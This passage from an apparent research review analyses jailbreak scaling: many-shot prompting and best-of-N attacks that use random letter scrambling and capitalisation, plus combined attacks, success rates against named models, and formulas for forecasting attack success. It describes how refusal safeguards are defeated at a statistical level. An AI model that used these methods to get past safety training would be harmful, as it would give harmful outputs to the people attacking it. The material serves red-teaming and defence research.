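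Their results on content fit the Bayesian picture better. When they kept the number of harmful examples fixed and added harmless ones, compliance with harmful requests fell in Llama and Gemma and did not detectably change in OLMo. A Bayesian learner could treat harmless examples as evidence that it is a well-behaved assistant. But harmless examples made an earlier version of OLMo, which had been through only supervised fine-tuning, more compliant with harmful requests. This effect disappeared after training on preferred and rejected answers. That training seems to have changed what the model treats a harmless example as evidence for, which is more than a change in its prior.

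Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the theory more directly. If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it would make after seeing more data drawn from its own predictions. Otherwise it could expect to change its mind in a known direction, and it should have done so already. Falck and colleagues found that language models violate this condition and that their uncertainty doesn't shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires, and they conclude that the hypothesis is false. Arora and colleagues claim only that models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning. A formula can describe average behaviour well even if no individual step follows Bayes' theorem, but the violation matters for arguments that depend on the theorem holding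 exactly, such as the proof by Wolf and colleagues (2023) that a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour a model is capable of.

### A law in between

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combine the two accounts. They keep the prior and the odds but let the evidence build up more slowly than the number of examples, using a discount from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). If the NLL of the nth example falls as n^(−α), then adding it up over N examples gives a total that grows as N^(1−α). With that total as the evidence, the law becomes

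log-odds after N shots = b + γ·N^(1−α)

where b is the logarithm of the prior odds and γ is a constant. The odds are even at N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)). With α = 0, this is the Bayesian law and its fixed cost. As α approaches 1, the cost of a lower prior becomes purely a multiplication. Dai and Patel assume that extreme case in their statistics, where the log-odds rise with the logarithm of the number of examples.

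With α = 0.5, γ = 1 and prior odds of 1 in 22,000, the attacker needs 100 shots for even odds of success and 149 for a 90% chance. Cutting the prior odds by a factor of a million raises these numbers to 567 and 677. The increase is 467 shots (a factor of 5.7) in the first case and 528 (a factor of 4.5) in the second, so it is neither a fixed number of shots nor a fixed multiple. Lowering the prior protects the model more than it would under the pure Bayesian law, but raising success from 50% to 90% takes far fewer extra shots than under the power law.

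Bigelow and colleagues tested this on yes-or-no personality questions with up to 128 examples, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They also changed the prior directly through activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal activations to push it towards or away from a behaviour. In their theory, steering adds a constant to the log-odds. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the law's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The correlation was 0.97 for predictions of the number of examples at which the odds became even. The law also worked for a harmless task in which the model had to learn scrambled labels for financial news, which further supports the idea that jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning.

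These are good results, but many S-shaped formulas would correlate highly with curves that run from near 0 to near 1. The test held out steering strengths, not prompt lengths, so it doesn't show that the law can predict the effect of prompts much longer than those tried.

Researchers could tell the laws apart by lowering a model's prior by several known amounts, through steering or a little fine-tuning, and measuring how many extra shots it takes to reach 10%, 50%, 90% and 99% success. A constant number of extra shots across these levels would support the Bayesian law, while a constant multiple of the original number of shots would support the power law. The high success rates matter most because the predictions differ there by a factor of hundreds. Anil and colleagues' lines for the psychopathy questions stayed straight on logarithmic axes even at NLLs well below 1, which favours the power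 law. But those lines are averages over many questions, and an average of Bayesian curves with different speeds can look like a power law even if no single question follows one. Researchers would therefore have to measure each question separately.

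## How does success grow with repeated, randomly altered attempts?

Hughes and colleagues tested best-of-N jailbreaking on 159 requests from HarmBench, the public collection that Anil and colleagues had also used. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request. The text alterations scrambled letters within words, changed capitals at random and occasionally replaced a character. GPT-4o judged the responses. Before the human review, filters discarded replies that were very short or mostly restated the request.

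Running the whole attack many times would have been expensive, so the curves come from one run per request. The team put each request's recorded failures and its one success in random order, counted the attempts needed to reach the success, and averaged over 100 reshuffles. This is a form of bootstrapping, which estimates how much a result could vary by resampling the data already collected.

The reshuffling makes the attack appear to need fewer attempts than it did. If a request first succeeded at attempt 1,000, a reshuffle has a one-in-ten chance of placing that success among the first 100 attempts, so the request counts as a tenth of a success at 100 attempts. Requests that first succeeded within 100 attempts still count in full. According to Hughes and colleagues, first successes were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. If so, the rate they report for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 100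 attempts is about 8 percentage points too high. The rate at 10,000 attempts is a plain count, so reshuffling doesn't affect it.

The error bars on the curves show only how much the results vary with the order of the attempts. They leave out the uncertainty from the choice of requests, which is about eight percentage points either way for a success rate near 50% on 159 requests.

### Results on models from 2024

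When the team sent each request once and unaltered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of them, which is one request out of 159. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none. With altered versions, the rates were much higher:

| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | 0.47 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | 0.38 |
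| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | 0.25 |

*Attack success rate for text requests, rounded, from Hughes and colleagues. The last column is the slope b implied by the rates at 100 and 10,000 attempts.*

More than half of the requests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet eventually answered took no more than 100 attempts, though the reshuffling slightly inflates that share. The two Gemini models took the most attempts to jailbreak, even though the team had switched off Google's optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. The attack also succeeded on 52% of requests against a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to interrupt its own harmful outputs.

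For images and speech, the team made up to 7,200 attempts per request. With images, which showed the request as written text, success ranged from 25% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 88% on Claude 3 Opus. It was lower than with text prompts on every model (56% against 87% on GPT-4o, for example). With speech, success ranged from 59% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 87% on DiVA, an open research model. Gemini 1.5 Pro was more vulnerable to speech than to text, by more than ten percentage points. A model's safety training can therefore be considerably more effective for one type of input than for another.

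None of the models in the table is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The abstract of the final version, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, adds "reasoning models like o1" to the systems that the attack gets past, but it gives no success rate for them. Hughes, the first author, gave a figure for o1-mini, a smaller relative of OpenAI's o1, in the comments on the online announcement of the work. The attack succeeded on 69.2% of requests after 3,000 attempts, compared with nearly 90% for GPT-4o mini. The o1-mini rate is similar to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Reasoning seems to have helped somewhat, though the attack still succeeded on most requests, and the two OpenAI models may also differ in other ways that affect safety.

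### Fitting the line

The team fitted −log(ASR) = a·N^(−b) to points spaced evenly on the logarithmic scale so that the thousands of points at large N would not dominate the fit. They also left out the first five points.

A power law fits the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet closely. The model's −log(ASR) was 0.89 after 100 attempts, 0.47 after 1,000 and 0.25 after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplied it by about 0.53, and a constant factor gives a straight line on log-log axes. The fit was just as close for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

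The curves for other models departed slightly from a power law. The curve for GPT-4o mini got steeper towards the end, and the curve for GPT-4o bent the same way very slightly, so the attack was improving faster than a power law predicts. The curve for Claude 3 Opus got flatter. Hughes and colleagues attribute the flattening to the judge's mistakes. When the judge wrongly flagged a harmless response, the run stopped, and after a person corrected the mistake, the request counted as unbroken even though it had not had its full 10,000 attempts. If this explanation is right, the plateau is not evidence of how well Claude 3 Opus resists the attack.

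The steepest slope is nearly twice the shallowest, although Hughes and colleagues describe the slope as consistent across many models and the intercept as very different. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the two Gemini models have slopes of 0.25 to 0.29, while the other three lie between 0.36 and 0.47. This makes a large difference to the number of attempts an attacker needs. The lines also differ in height, with −log(ASR) after 100 attempts ranging from 0.42 on Claude 3 Opus to 2.2 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The reshuffling probably makes all the slopes too shallow, because it raises the success rate at 100 attempts and leaves the rate at 10,000 unchanged.

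### Forecasting a larger attack

A developer would like to predict from a small attack how well a large one could succeed. To test this, the team fitted the line to the first 1,000 attempts and extended it to 10,000 for text and 7,200 for images and speech. The forecasts missed the final success rate by an average of 4.6 percentage points (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for speech). The rates in the table rose by an average of 15 points between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, so the forecasts predicted most of the rise.

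The forecasts were accurate for models on which the attack did less well, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but consistently too low for models on which it did best. For a developer, underestimating the attack's success is worse than overestimating it. On GPT-4o, the forecast for 10,000 attempts was about 84%, 5 points below the actual 89%. Judging by the table, the attack had already reached 84% after around 4,000 attempts. A small error in the predicted success rate can therefore mean a large error in the number of attempts an attacker needs.

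Part of the forecasting error comes from requests that had not succeeded in the first 1,000 attempts. The reshuffling gives them no chance of success, although many succeeded later. Hughes and colleagues instead assigned each of these requests a small success probability, drawn at random from a range below the lowest one they had observed. They chose the width of this range using a separate run on GPT-4o mini. The change reduced the error from 5.0 to 3.3 points on GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the Gemini text models, the forecasts went from too low to too high, but were closer to the actual results. With image requests, the corrected forecasts overshot by 32% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26% on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

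The correction fails there because it assumes that the surviving requests are only somewhat harder than the hardest broken one, and on a robust model they may be much harder. A forecast therefore depends on the success probabilities of the requests that the small attack did not break, and the small attack provides the least information about those requests.

### What the alterations add

An attacker could also keep resending the same request unaltered. Hughes and colleagues compared the two approaches over 500 attempts. Altered requests succeeded 57% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 66% on GPT-4o and 23% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. This was about 22 times the rate for plain repetition on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.5 times on the other two. (The paper's discussion of this experiment appears to swap the Claude and GPT-4o figures, though its results table is correct.) Success also rose more steeply with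 altered requests, so their advantage grew with the number of attempts.

Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, mattered less. At temperature 0, a model almost always picks the most probable next token, so an unaltered request gets nearly the same answer each time, and repeating it achieved almost nothing except on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Best-of-N still worked at this setting. Compared with temperature 1, its success rate for text fell by only 0.7% on Claude 3 Opus, though by 27.7% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Because the model's own randomness adds so little at temperature 0, almost all of the attack's success there must come from the alterations.

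Prompts that had succeeded once were unreliable when reused. When the team sent them again 100 times at temperature 1, they produced harmful responses on average 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for speech. The text figures ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a larger speech test on Gemini 1.5 Flash, the median was only about 2%, so a typical successful recording had worked mostly by chance. At temperature 0, text prompts tended to work either nearly every time or almost never.

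Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits randomness rather than finding prompts that reliably work. This is true of many of the prompts, but it understates the role of the alterations. If every altered version of a request had the same chance of success, a winning prompt that took hundreds of attempts to find would work less than 1% of the time when sent again. The average success rates for resent prompts were 15% to 46%, which suggests that some versions are far more likely to succeed than others. Each new alteration gives the attacker another chance of finding one of these versions, as well as another chance of a lucky response. *Escaping Alignment* models the randomness of the alteration and the randomness of the response separately.

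The team looked for a pattern in the alterations that worked and found almost none. Their most detailed search used speech, where they had discovered the attack. Changing one property of a recording, such as its pitch, raised the success rate by at most about five percentage points. When they applied 480 random combinations of changes to every request, no combination succeeded on more than 4% of the requests. Simple statistical models trained to predict which recordings would succeed did only a little better than chance. The team also found no sign that particular changes worked better for particular topics.

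The successful recordings were also fragile. Speeding up the original speech by 10% before applying the same alteration made success about ten times less likely. Adding "please" and "thanks" cut the rate from 14.6% to 2.5%. Even regenerating the same alteration, which changed the sound file inaudibly, cut it to 9.7%.

This means there is probably no short list of dangerous alterations that defenders could train against or filter out. It also limits the attacker, because a success on one request helps little with the next, and small changes to a working prompt are more likely to break it than to improve it.

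### Adding a many-shot prompt

An attacker can also combine the two attacks. Hughes and colleagues put a many-shot prompt before each altered request they sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompt contained 100 examples, none of which overlapped with the HarmBench requests. They also altered the examples and shuffled their order for each attempt.

The many-shot prompt alone succeeded on 6.3% of the requests, about ten times the rate for a single plain request. That is far below the 31% that Anil and colleagues got on HarmBench requests with 128 examples and the older Claude 2.0, although the examples and the judging also differed. Best-of-N alone reached 74% after 6,000 attempts, while the combination reached 89% after the same number. The combination reached 74% after 218 attempts according to the paper's table of results, or 274 according to its introduction. The reported 28-fold reduction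 in attempts matches the 218.

The examples in the many-shot prompt seem to have lowered the line with little effect on its steepness. The combined attack's success rate rose from 74% at 218 attempts to 89% at 6,000, which gives a slope of about 0.29 (0.31 if the first count is 274 instead of 218), compared with 0.28 for best-of-N alone. Two points are not much evidence about a slope, but the result makes sense if the examples make almost every request easier by a similar factor. Because the line is so shallow, lowering it by about 60% was enough to cut the number of attempts needed by more than 95%.

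### The requests that hold out

The number of attempts needed varied enormously between requests, and requests that needed more attempts on one model tended to need more on others. For each model, the team ranked the 159 requests by the number of attempts before the first success, with requests that never succeeded tied for last. The correlation between two models' rankings was between 0.6 and 0.8 for most pairs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

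The correlation between different models' rankings is stronger than it looks, because chance affects every ranking. Repeated attacks on GPT-4o mini with different random alterations produced rankings that had correlations of 0.78 and 0.86 with other runs on the same model. One model's ranking therefore predicts another's almost as well as it predicts a second run on the same model. Llama 3 with circuit breakers was an exception, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, which suggests that the defence protects a somewhat different set of requests.

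The ranking of requests by difficulty carried over between models better than the number of attempts each request needed. The same request could take a handful of attempts in one run and thousands in another, partly because models differ in how well they resist and partly because the number of attempts before a rare success varies widely by chance. A developer could therefore use an older model to predict which requests will be hardest on a new one, but not how many attempts they will take.

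The large differences between requests also explain why the success rate climbs gradually. The attack broke half of the requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet within 250 attempts. If every request had been equally hard, with a success probability of about 0.28% per attempt, the attack would have broken 24% within 100 attempts and 94% within 1,000. The reported rates were 41% and 63%.

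## Why does the average follow a power law when each request does not?

Best-of-N success climbs gradually because of differences between requests, but it isn't obvious why those differences should produce a power law. If a single attempt on a given request succeeds with probability p, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, because each attempt uses a fresh alteration and gets a fresh response. This chance falls exponentially, since every further attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that although every request's curve falls exponentially, the average over requests falls as a power law, which is far slower.

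The argument holds even though some alterations of a request work much better than others. *Escaping Alignment* points out that if the attacker gets only one response to each alteration, only p, the average success probability over all alterations, matters.

Schaeffer and colleagues also plotted the curves for individual tasks, using the jailbreaking data from Hughes and colleagues and a second dataset in which small open models called Pythia tried 128 mathematics problems 10,000 times each. They report exponential curves in both. The mathematics data are better evidence, because the jailbreaking runs stopped soon after the first success. If a request has one success in n attempts, their formula for estimating its curve gives a success rate of k/n after k attempts, which is a straight line whatever the true shape. For jailbreaking, the main support for the exponential shape is therefore the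 arithmetic above.

### From one request to the average

The derivation uses the density f(p), which describes how p is distributed across requests. The share of requests with p between two values is the area under f between those values.

1. When p is small, (1 − p)^N is almost exactly e^(−pN). A request with p = 1/N has a 37% chance of surviving N attempts, and one with p = 10/N has a chance of about 0.005%.
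2. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is the average of these chances, 1 − ASR@N ≈ ∫ e^(−pN)·f(p) dp.
3. When N is large, only requests with p close to zero contribute. Suppose that f(p) behaves like C·p^(b−1) there, where C and b are positive constants. (This C has nothing to do with the C in the many-shot formula.)
4. Substituting u = pN turns the integral into C·N^(−b)·∫ u^(b−1)·e^(−u) du. The part that is left to integrate no longer contains N. Mathematicians call its value Γ(b), the gamma function.
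5. When the ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is almost equal to 1 − ASR, so −log(ASR@N) ≈ C·Γ(b)·N^(−b).

This is the formula that Hughes and colleagues fitted, with a = C·Γ(b). The slope b depends only on the left tail of the distribution, where the hardest requests are.

A rougher argument gives nearly the same answer. After N attempts, the attack has broken most requests with p above 1/N and few of those with p below it. The share of requests with p below 1/N is (C/b)·N^(−b), which overestimates the share still unbroken by at most 13% when b is between 0 and 1. The slope therefore measures how quickly requests become rarer as p falls. With b = 0.3, about half of the requests with p below 1 in 1,000 also have p below 1 in 10,000, and about half of those have p below 1 in 100,000.

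Mathematicians already knew that the right mixture of exponentials adds up to a power law. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had derived one for repeated attempts by assuming that the tasks' failure probabilities follow a particular family of distributions. The theorem by Schaeffer and colleagues is more general because it constrains the distribution only near zero. They also argue the converse, that if the averaged curve falls as A·N^(−b), then the density near zero must behave like (A/Γ(b))·p^(b−1).

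The converse holds only if no share of the requests has p exactly zero, because impossible requests would make the curve level off. The density must also be well-behaved near zero. The paper's formal statement requires it to be continuous down to zero, which can't be right for slopes below 1, where the density grows without limit as p approaches zero. It is enough for the density to only rise or only fall near zero, an alternative the paper mentions in a remark.

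Other kinds of left tail produce other curves:

| Requests with p near zero | Unbroken share at large N |
|---|---|
| None below some minimum p | Falls exponentially |
| Extremely rare, with density like e^(−1/p) | Falls faster than any power law, but slower than exponentially |
| Density level and above zero | Power law with slope 1 |
| Density rising as p^(b−1), with b below 1 | Power law with slope b |
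| Some requests with p exactly zero | Levels off above zero |

The second row is a case of a result in *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper that restates the theorem for problem-solving. The fourth row is the relevant one for best-of-N. Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the text results and found slopes from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini.

### A worked example

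The Beta distribution is a family of densities for quantities between 0 and 1. Its first constant sets the shape near zero and therefore the slope. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Beta(0.4, 4) distribution in a simulation with 159 requests. Its density is proportional to p^(−0.6)·(1 − p)^3, so b is 0.4. The average p is 0.4/4.4, or about 9%.

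They also give an exact formula for the unbroken share, which for these values is

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(4.4)/Γ(4)] · [Γ(4 + N)/Γ(4.4 + N)] ≈ 1.69·N^(−0.4)

The table compares this set with a single request and with a set whose requests are all equally hard.

| Attempts | Requests drawn from Beta(0.4, 4) | One request with p = 0.01 | All requests with p = 0.091 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
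| 10 | 40.7% | 9.6% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 63.4% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | 99.996% | over 99.999% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | over 99.999% | over 99.999% |

*Chance of at least one success, or the expected share of requests broken.*

The single request is much harder to break on the first attempt than the average request in the varied set, but it has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of staying unbroken through 1,000 attempts. More than a tenth of the varied set is still unbroken after that many. The set in the last column has the same first-attempt success rate as the varied set, so a test with one attempt per request couldn't distinguish them, but almost nothing in it is still unbroken after 100 attempts.

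On logarithmic axes, the varied set gives a nearly straight line from the start. The slope of −log(ASR) is 0.43 between 1 and 10 attempts, then 0.47, 0.44 and 0.41 over the next three tenfold increases, approaching 0.4. The theorem guarantees a power law only at large N, but someone who fitted a line to the first thousand attempts would not notice the deviation from one.

About 12% of the requests in this set have a p below 1 in 1,000. They account for about 0.04% of the successes on the first attempt, but about 88% of the requests still unbroken after 1,000 attempts. Leaving them out of the set would eliminate the power law without any change to the model or the attack. The attack would break 98.6% of the remaining requests within 1,000 attempts, and after 10,000 the expected unbroken share would be about 1 in 4 million instead of 4.2%.

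### Do real requests have such a tail?

Schaeffer and colleagues estimated p for each request and fitted a distribution similar to the Beta, but with an adjustable maximum. They needed the adjustable maximum because even the easiest tasks often had a p of only 0.01 to 0.1. The fits were good for most models. They also compared the exponent of the fitted left tail with the slope of the averaged curve. The two agreed closely for the mathematics problems and less closely for jailbreaking. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this is because the early stopping leaves very few successes from which to estimate each p.

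This comparison checks consistency more than it tests the theory, since both numbers come from the same attempts and the averaged curve follows mathematically from the distribution. The shape of the distribution is still an open question, and 10,000 attempts provide little information about values of p far below 1 in 10,000. If a request never succeeded, the researchers know only that its p is probably small. Their method uses this information by fitting the distribution so that the share of it too close to zero to measure matches the share of requests that never succeeded. On artificial data with a known exponent, the method had about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the averaged curve. They did not run the same test on the jailbreaking data.

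Replacing 1 − ASR with −log(ASR) is also a problem for real results, because the two forms of the law agree only when the ASR is close to 100%, as Feng and colleagues note. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, half of the requests were still unbroken after 10,000 attempts. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, −log(ASR) fell with a slope of 0.25, but the unbroken share, 1 − ASR, fell with a slope of about 0.13. Neither number is a reliable estimate of the exponent of that model's left tail. The explanation is better supported for GPT-4o mini, where the two slopes are closer, at 0.47 and about 0.43.

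Meta's Llama 3 8B is an exception. In the data that Schaeffer and colleagues analysed, its −log(ASR) fell faster than any power law. They attribute this to the attack breaking every request within its budget, which left the set without a heavy left tail. The individual requests still had exponential curves, like those of the other models. The theory predicts this faster fall when the tail is missing, although a larger set of requests might have included some hard enough to restore it.

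But the exception depends on who judged the responses. Hughes and colleagues report a 94% success rate after human review, which leaves about ten of the 159 requests without a successful jailbreak. They also describe a plateau in the Llama results at large N, which they attribute to the regrading. Schaeffer and colleagues probably used the automated judge's verdicts from before the review. If so, relabelling about ten requests was enough to turn a curve that fell faster than a power law into one that levelled off.

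The theorem leaves open why requests should have a left tail of this shape. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers try to include a wide spread of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to datasets that produce striking patterns such as power laws. Neither conjecture has much to do with how safety training works. The mathematics results also suggest that safety training isn't needed for the pattern, since they followed power laws even though refusals played no part in them, with slopes from 0.19 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.37 for the largest. But a spread of difficulty alone doesn't guarantee a power law. *Escaping Alignment* proposes a distribution with a thinner left tail, under which the slope changes slowly with N.

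### What the slope describes

The best-of-N slope therefore depends on the set of requests, the model, the attack and the judge. Feng and colleagues say that the constants they fit may also change with the set of requests. A slope reported for "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" reflects how 159 HarmBench requests vary in difficulty for that model, under one way of altering text and one standard of harm.

Part of that variation comes from the requests, since requests that are hard on one model tend to be hard on others. The model and the attack also matter. Slopes differed by a factor of nearly two between models tested with the same requests, attack and judge. Feng and colleagues compared random alterations with a method called ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1 mini, using the same requests and judge. Random alterations did worse on the first attempt but had overtaken ADV-LLM by the fifteenth. The ranking of attacks or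 models can therefore reverse as the number of attempts grows.

A shallow slope means that some requests are far harder to break than the rest, not that the model protects every request well. The attack may still break many of the easier requests within 100 attempts, as it did on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Why the many-shot slope is different

The many-shot curve looks much the same on logarithmic axes, but it has a different cause, which is what the model learns from the examples in one prompt. On the Bayesian account, each harmful example raises the odds of a harmful answer. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) applies this account to models that handle more than text.

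Best-of-N attempts do not build on each other in this way. A request with a p of 0.001 has that chance of success on the first attempt and on the ten-thousandth. The averaged curve flattens because the easy requests have already succeeded and the hard ones remain. A steep best-of-N slope means that few requests are much harder than the others, whereas a steep many-shot slope means that the model learns quickly from examples. A model's slope for one attack therefore gives no direct information about its slope for the other.

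Averaging could still contribute to the many-shot curve. Under the two-task Bayesian law from Arora and colleagues, the NLL of a one-word harmful answer eventually falls exponentially with the number of shots if the answer is certain under the harmful task. If each request has its own rate of decline, r, and the density of these rates behaves like r^(b−1) near zero, the derivation above applies with r in place of p, and the average NLL falls as n^(−b). The published many-shot curves are averages, so they can't rule this out. But r would still measure how fast the model learns from the prompt, and best-of-N has no equivalent of that learning.

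## Is the best-of-N curve really a power law, and how far can it be extrapolated?

To forecast the success rate of a larger best-of-N attack, researchers have to assume something about the requests that a smaller attack did not break. If 100 attempts on a request have all failed, the attack might succeed on it once in 200 attempts, once in a million, or never. Papers published in 2026 make three different assumptions, each leading to a different curve.

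### A fixed slope

Feng and colleagues keep the power law. They assume that single-attempt success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, and they fit it to the number of successes on each request in n attempts. The fit allows for the fact that zero successes in 100 attempts is compatible with many small values of p. They take only the exponent b from this fit and start the forecast from the measured success rate:

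1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^b

If 30% of requests are still unbroken after 100 attempts and the exponent b is 0.4, then about 12% (30% × 10^(−0.4)) should still be unbroken after 1,000 attempts.

They tested this on 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge. The attacks were random text alterations, ADV-LLM (a model trained to write strings that make other models comply) and Jailbreak-R1 (a model trained to rewrite requests). The targets were GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They made 10,000 attempts on each request to get accurate success rates, then used a random 100 of them to forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method.

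The baseline is easy to beat because it sets each request's p to the share of successes in its 100 attempts, which gives any request without a success a zero chance of ever succeeding. The team also tried extending a straight line, as Hughes and colleagues did, and found it generally less accurate than the team's own formula, but the 12.04 figure does not measure that difference.

For random alterations alone, the average error was 2.8 points. The largest error was on GPT-4.1 mini under one of the judges, where the forecast was 82.5% and the actual rate was 88.6%. With the fitted exponent of 0.31, the formula would not reach 88.6% until about 3,900 attempts, nearly four times the actual number.

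The fitted distributions also explain why random alterations overtake ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1 mini as the number of attempts grows. ADV-LLM has a higher average p than random alterations (27% versus 15%) but a lower exponent (0.16 versus 0.37). After 1,000 attempts, ADV-LLM had succeeded on 75% of the requests and random alterations on 93%.

The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in 9 of the 12 combinations. This only weakly supports the power law, because a test on 159 requests mostly checks the bulk of the distribution, while the curve at large N depends on the distribution's edge. Feng and colleagues also describe a version that allows for impossible requests, but a small test can't distinguish those from very hard ones.

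### An added exponential term

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that some curves fall much faster than a power law. They added a computed string to each request to weaken the model's refusal, then sampled many responses to the resulting prompt. The share of requests with no successful jailbreak fell roughly as a power law without the string, but could fall exponentially with it.

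Their explanation is that a strong enough string gives even the safest request some minimum chance of a harmful response. The formula follows in five steps:

1. Let s be the chance that one response is safe, so s = 1 − p. The unbroken share after k responses is the average of s^k over requests.
2. Suppose that s can approach a maximum of e^(−μ) but never exceed it. If μ is 0, some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe. If μ is 0.01, every request has at least about a 1% chance of a harmful response on each attempt.
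3. Write s = e^(−μ)·(1 − ε), where ε measures how far a request is from that maximum. Suppose that the share of requests with ε below a small value x is c·x^ν.
4. Then s^k is approximately e^(−μk)·e^(−εk). The first factor is the same for every request, so it comes outside the average.
5. The average of e^(−εk) is c·Γ(ν+1)·k^(−ν), by the same integral as in the left-tail theorem.

The result is

1 − ASR@k ≈ c·Γ(ν+1)·k^(−ν)·e^(−μk)

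On logarithmic axes, the slope of this curve at k attempts is ν + μk. With ν = 0.4 and μ = 0.001, it is 0.5 at 100 attempts, 1.4 at 1,000 and 10.4 at 10,000. Someone who stopped at 100 attempts would see something close to a power law and, by extrapolating it, badly underestimate how well the attack works with more attempts.

Halder and colleagues report this pattern on several Llama and OLMo models, using two methods to compute the string. The curve for a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed nearly straight under attack, while the curve for Llama 3.2 3B bent sharply. They conclude that the form of the law depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. They also built a simplified model, based on the physics of disordered magnets, in which an attack shifts probability towards unsafe clusters of outputs. A weak shift gives a power law, and a strong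 one adds the exponential term. One mechanism could therefore produce both kinds of curve, though real language models may work differently.

### A slope that keeps rising

Marco Biroli argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the slope is never constant. He assigns each request a barrier, E = −log p, so a p of 10% gives a barrier of 2.3 and a p of 1 in 10,000 gives a barrier of 9.2. He assumes that barriers follow a normal distribution across requests, so p follows a log-normal distribution.

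After N attempts, the requests still unbroken are mostly those with barriers above log N. The curve is a power law only if the share of requests above a given barrier falls by the same factor for each unit increase in the barrier. If barriers follow a bell curve, the share falls by a larger factor with each unit, so the slope rises with N. At very large N, the slope is roughly (log N − m)/σ², where m is the average barrier and σ is the standard deviation, so it rises more slowly when requests differ more in difficulty.

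In his main experiments, Biroli added random noise to the numbers that represent each word inside the model instead of altering the letters of the request. This requires access to the model's weights. He used 400 requests from AdvBench, another public collection of harmful requests. To fit his law, he made 100 noisy versions of each request and sampled 300 responses to each version. He then ran a separate attack on two models, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, with 10,000 noisy versions and one response to each.

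On the 3B model, he reports that the slope of the unbroken share rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after hundreds of attempts. The low starting value isn't evidence against a power law, because this slope always starts low when most requests are unbroken. The Beta(0.4, 4) distribution, for example, gives a power law, but its slope is 0.19 between 1 and 10 attempts and 0.35 between 10 and 100 before it settles near 0.40. Whether the measured slope also settles matters more than where it starts.

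The best evidence that it doesn't comes from the 7B model, where no single request made up more than half of the unbroken share at any point up to 5,000 attempts:

| Attempts | Measured slope | Biroli's law |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

*Slope of the unbroken share on Qwen2.5 7B, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge.*

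A power law fitted to the first 100 attempts gives slopes of only 0.13 to 0.28 over the same range. Biroli then compared forecasts of the unbroken share between 100 and 10,000 attempts:

| Model and judge | Biroli's law | Beta fit | Straight-line power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.55 | 2.62 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, two judges agree | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | 1.07 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
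| Qwen2.5 7B, two judges agree | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

*Typical factor by which each forecast missed the unbroken share, converted from the average logarithmic errors. A value of 1 is a perfect forecast.*

The second judge was Granite Guardian, a small safety classifier that flags far more responses. With its verdicts alone, Biroli's law was off by a factor of about 1.2 on both models, while the Beta fit was off by 1.6 on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger. Under the stricter labels, Biroli's law also had much smaller errors than the Beta fit when he fitted both to a random half of the 400 requests and forecast the other half.

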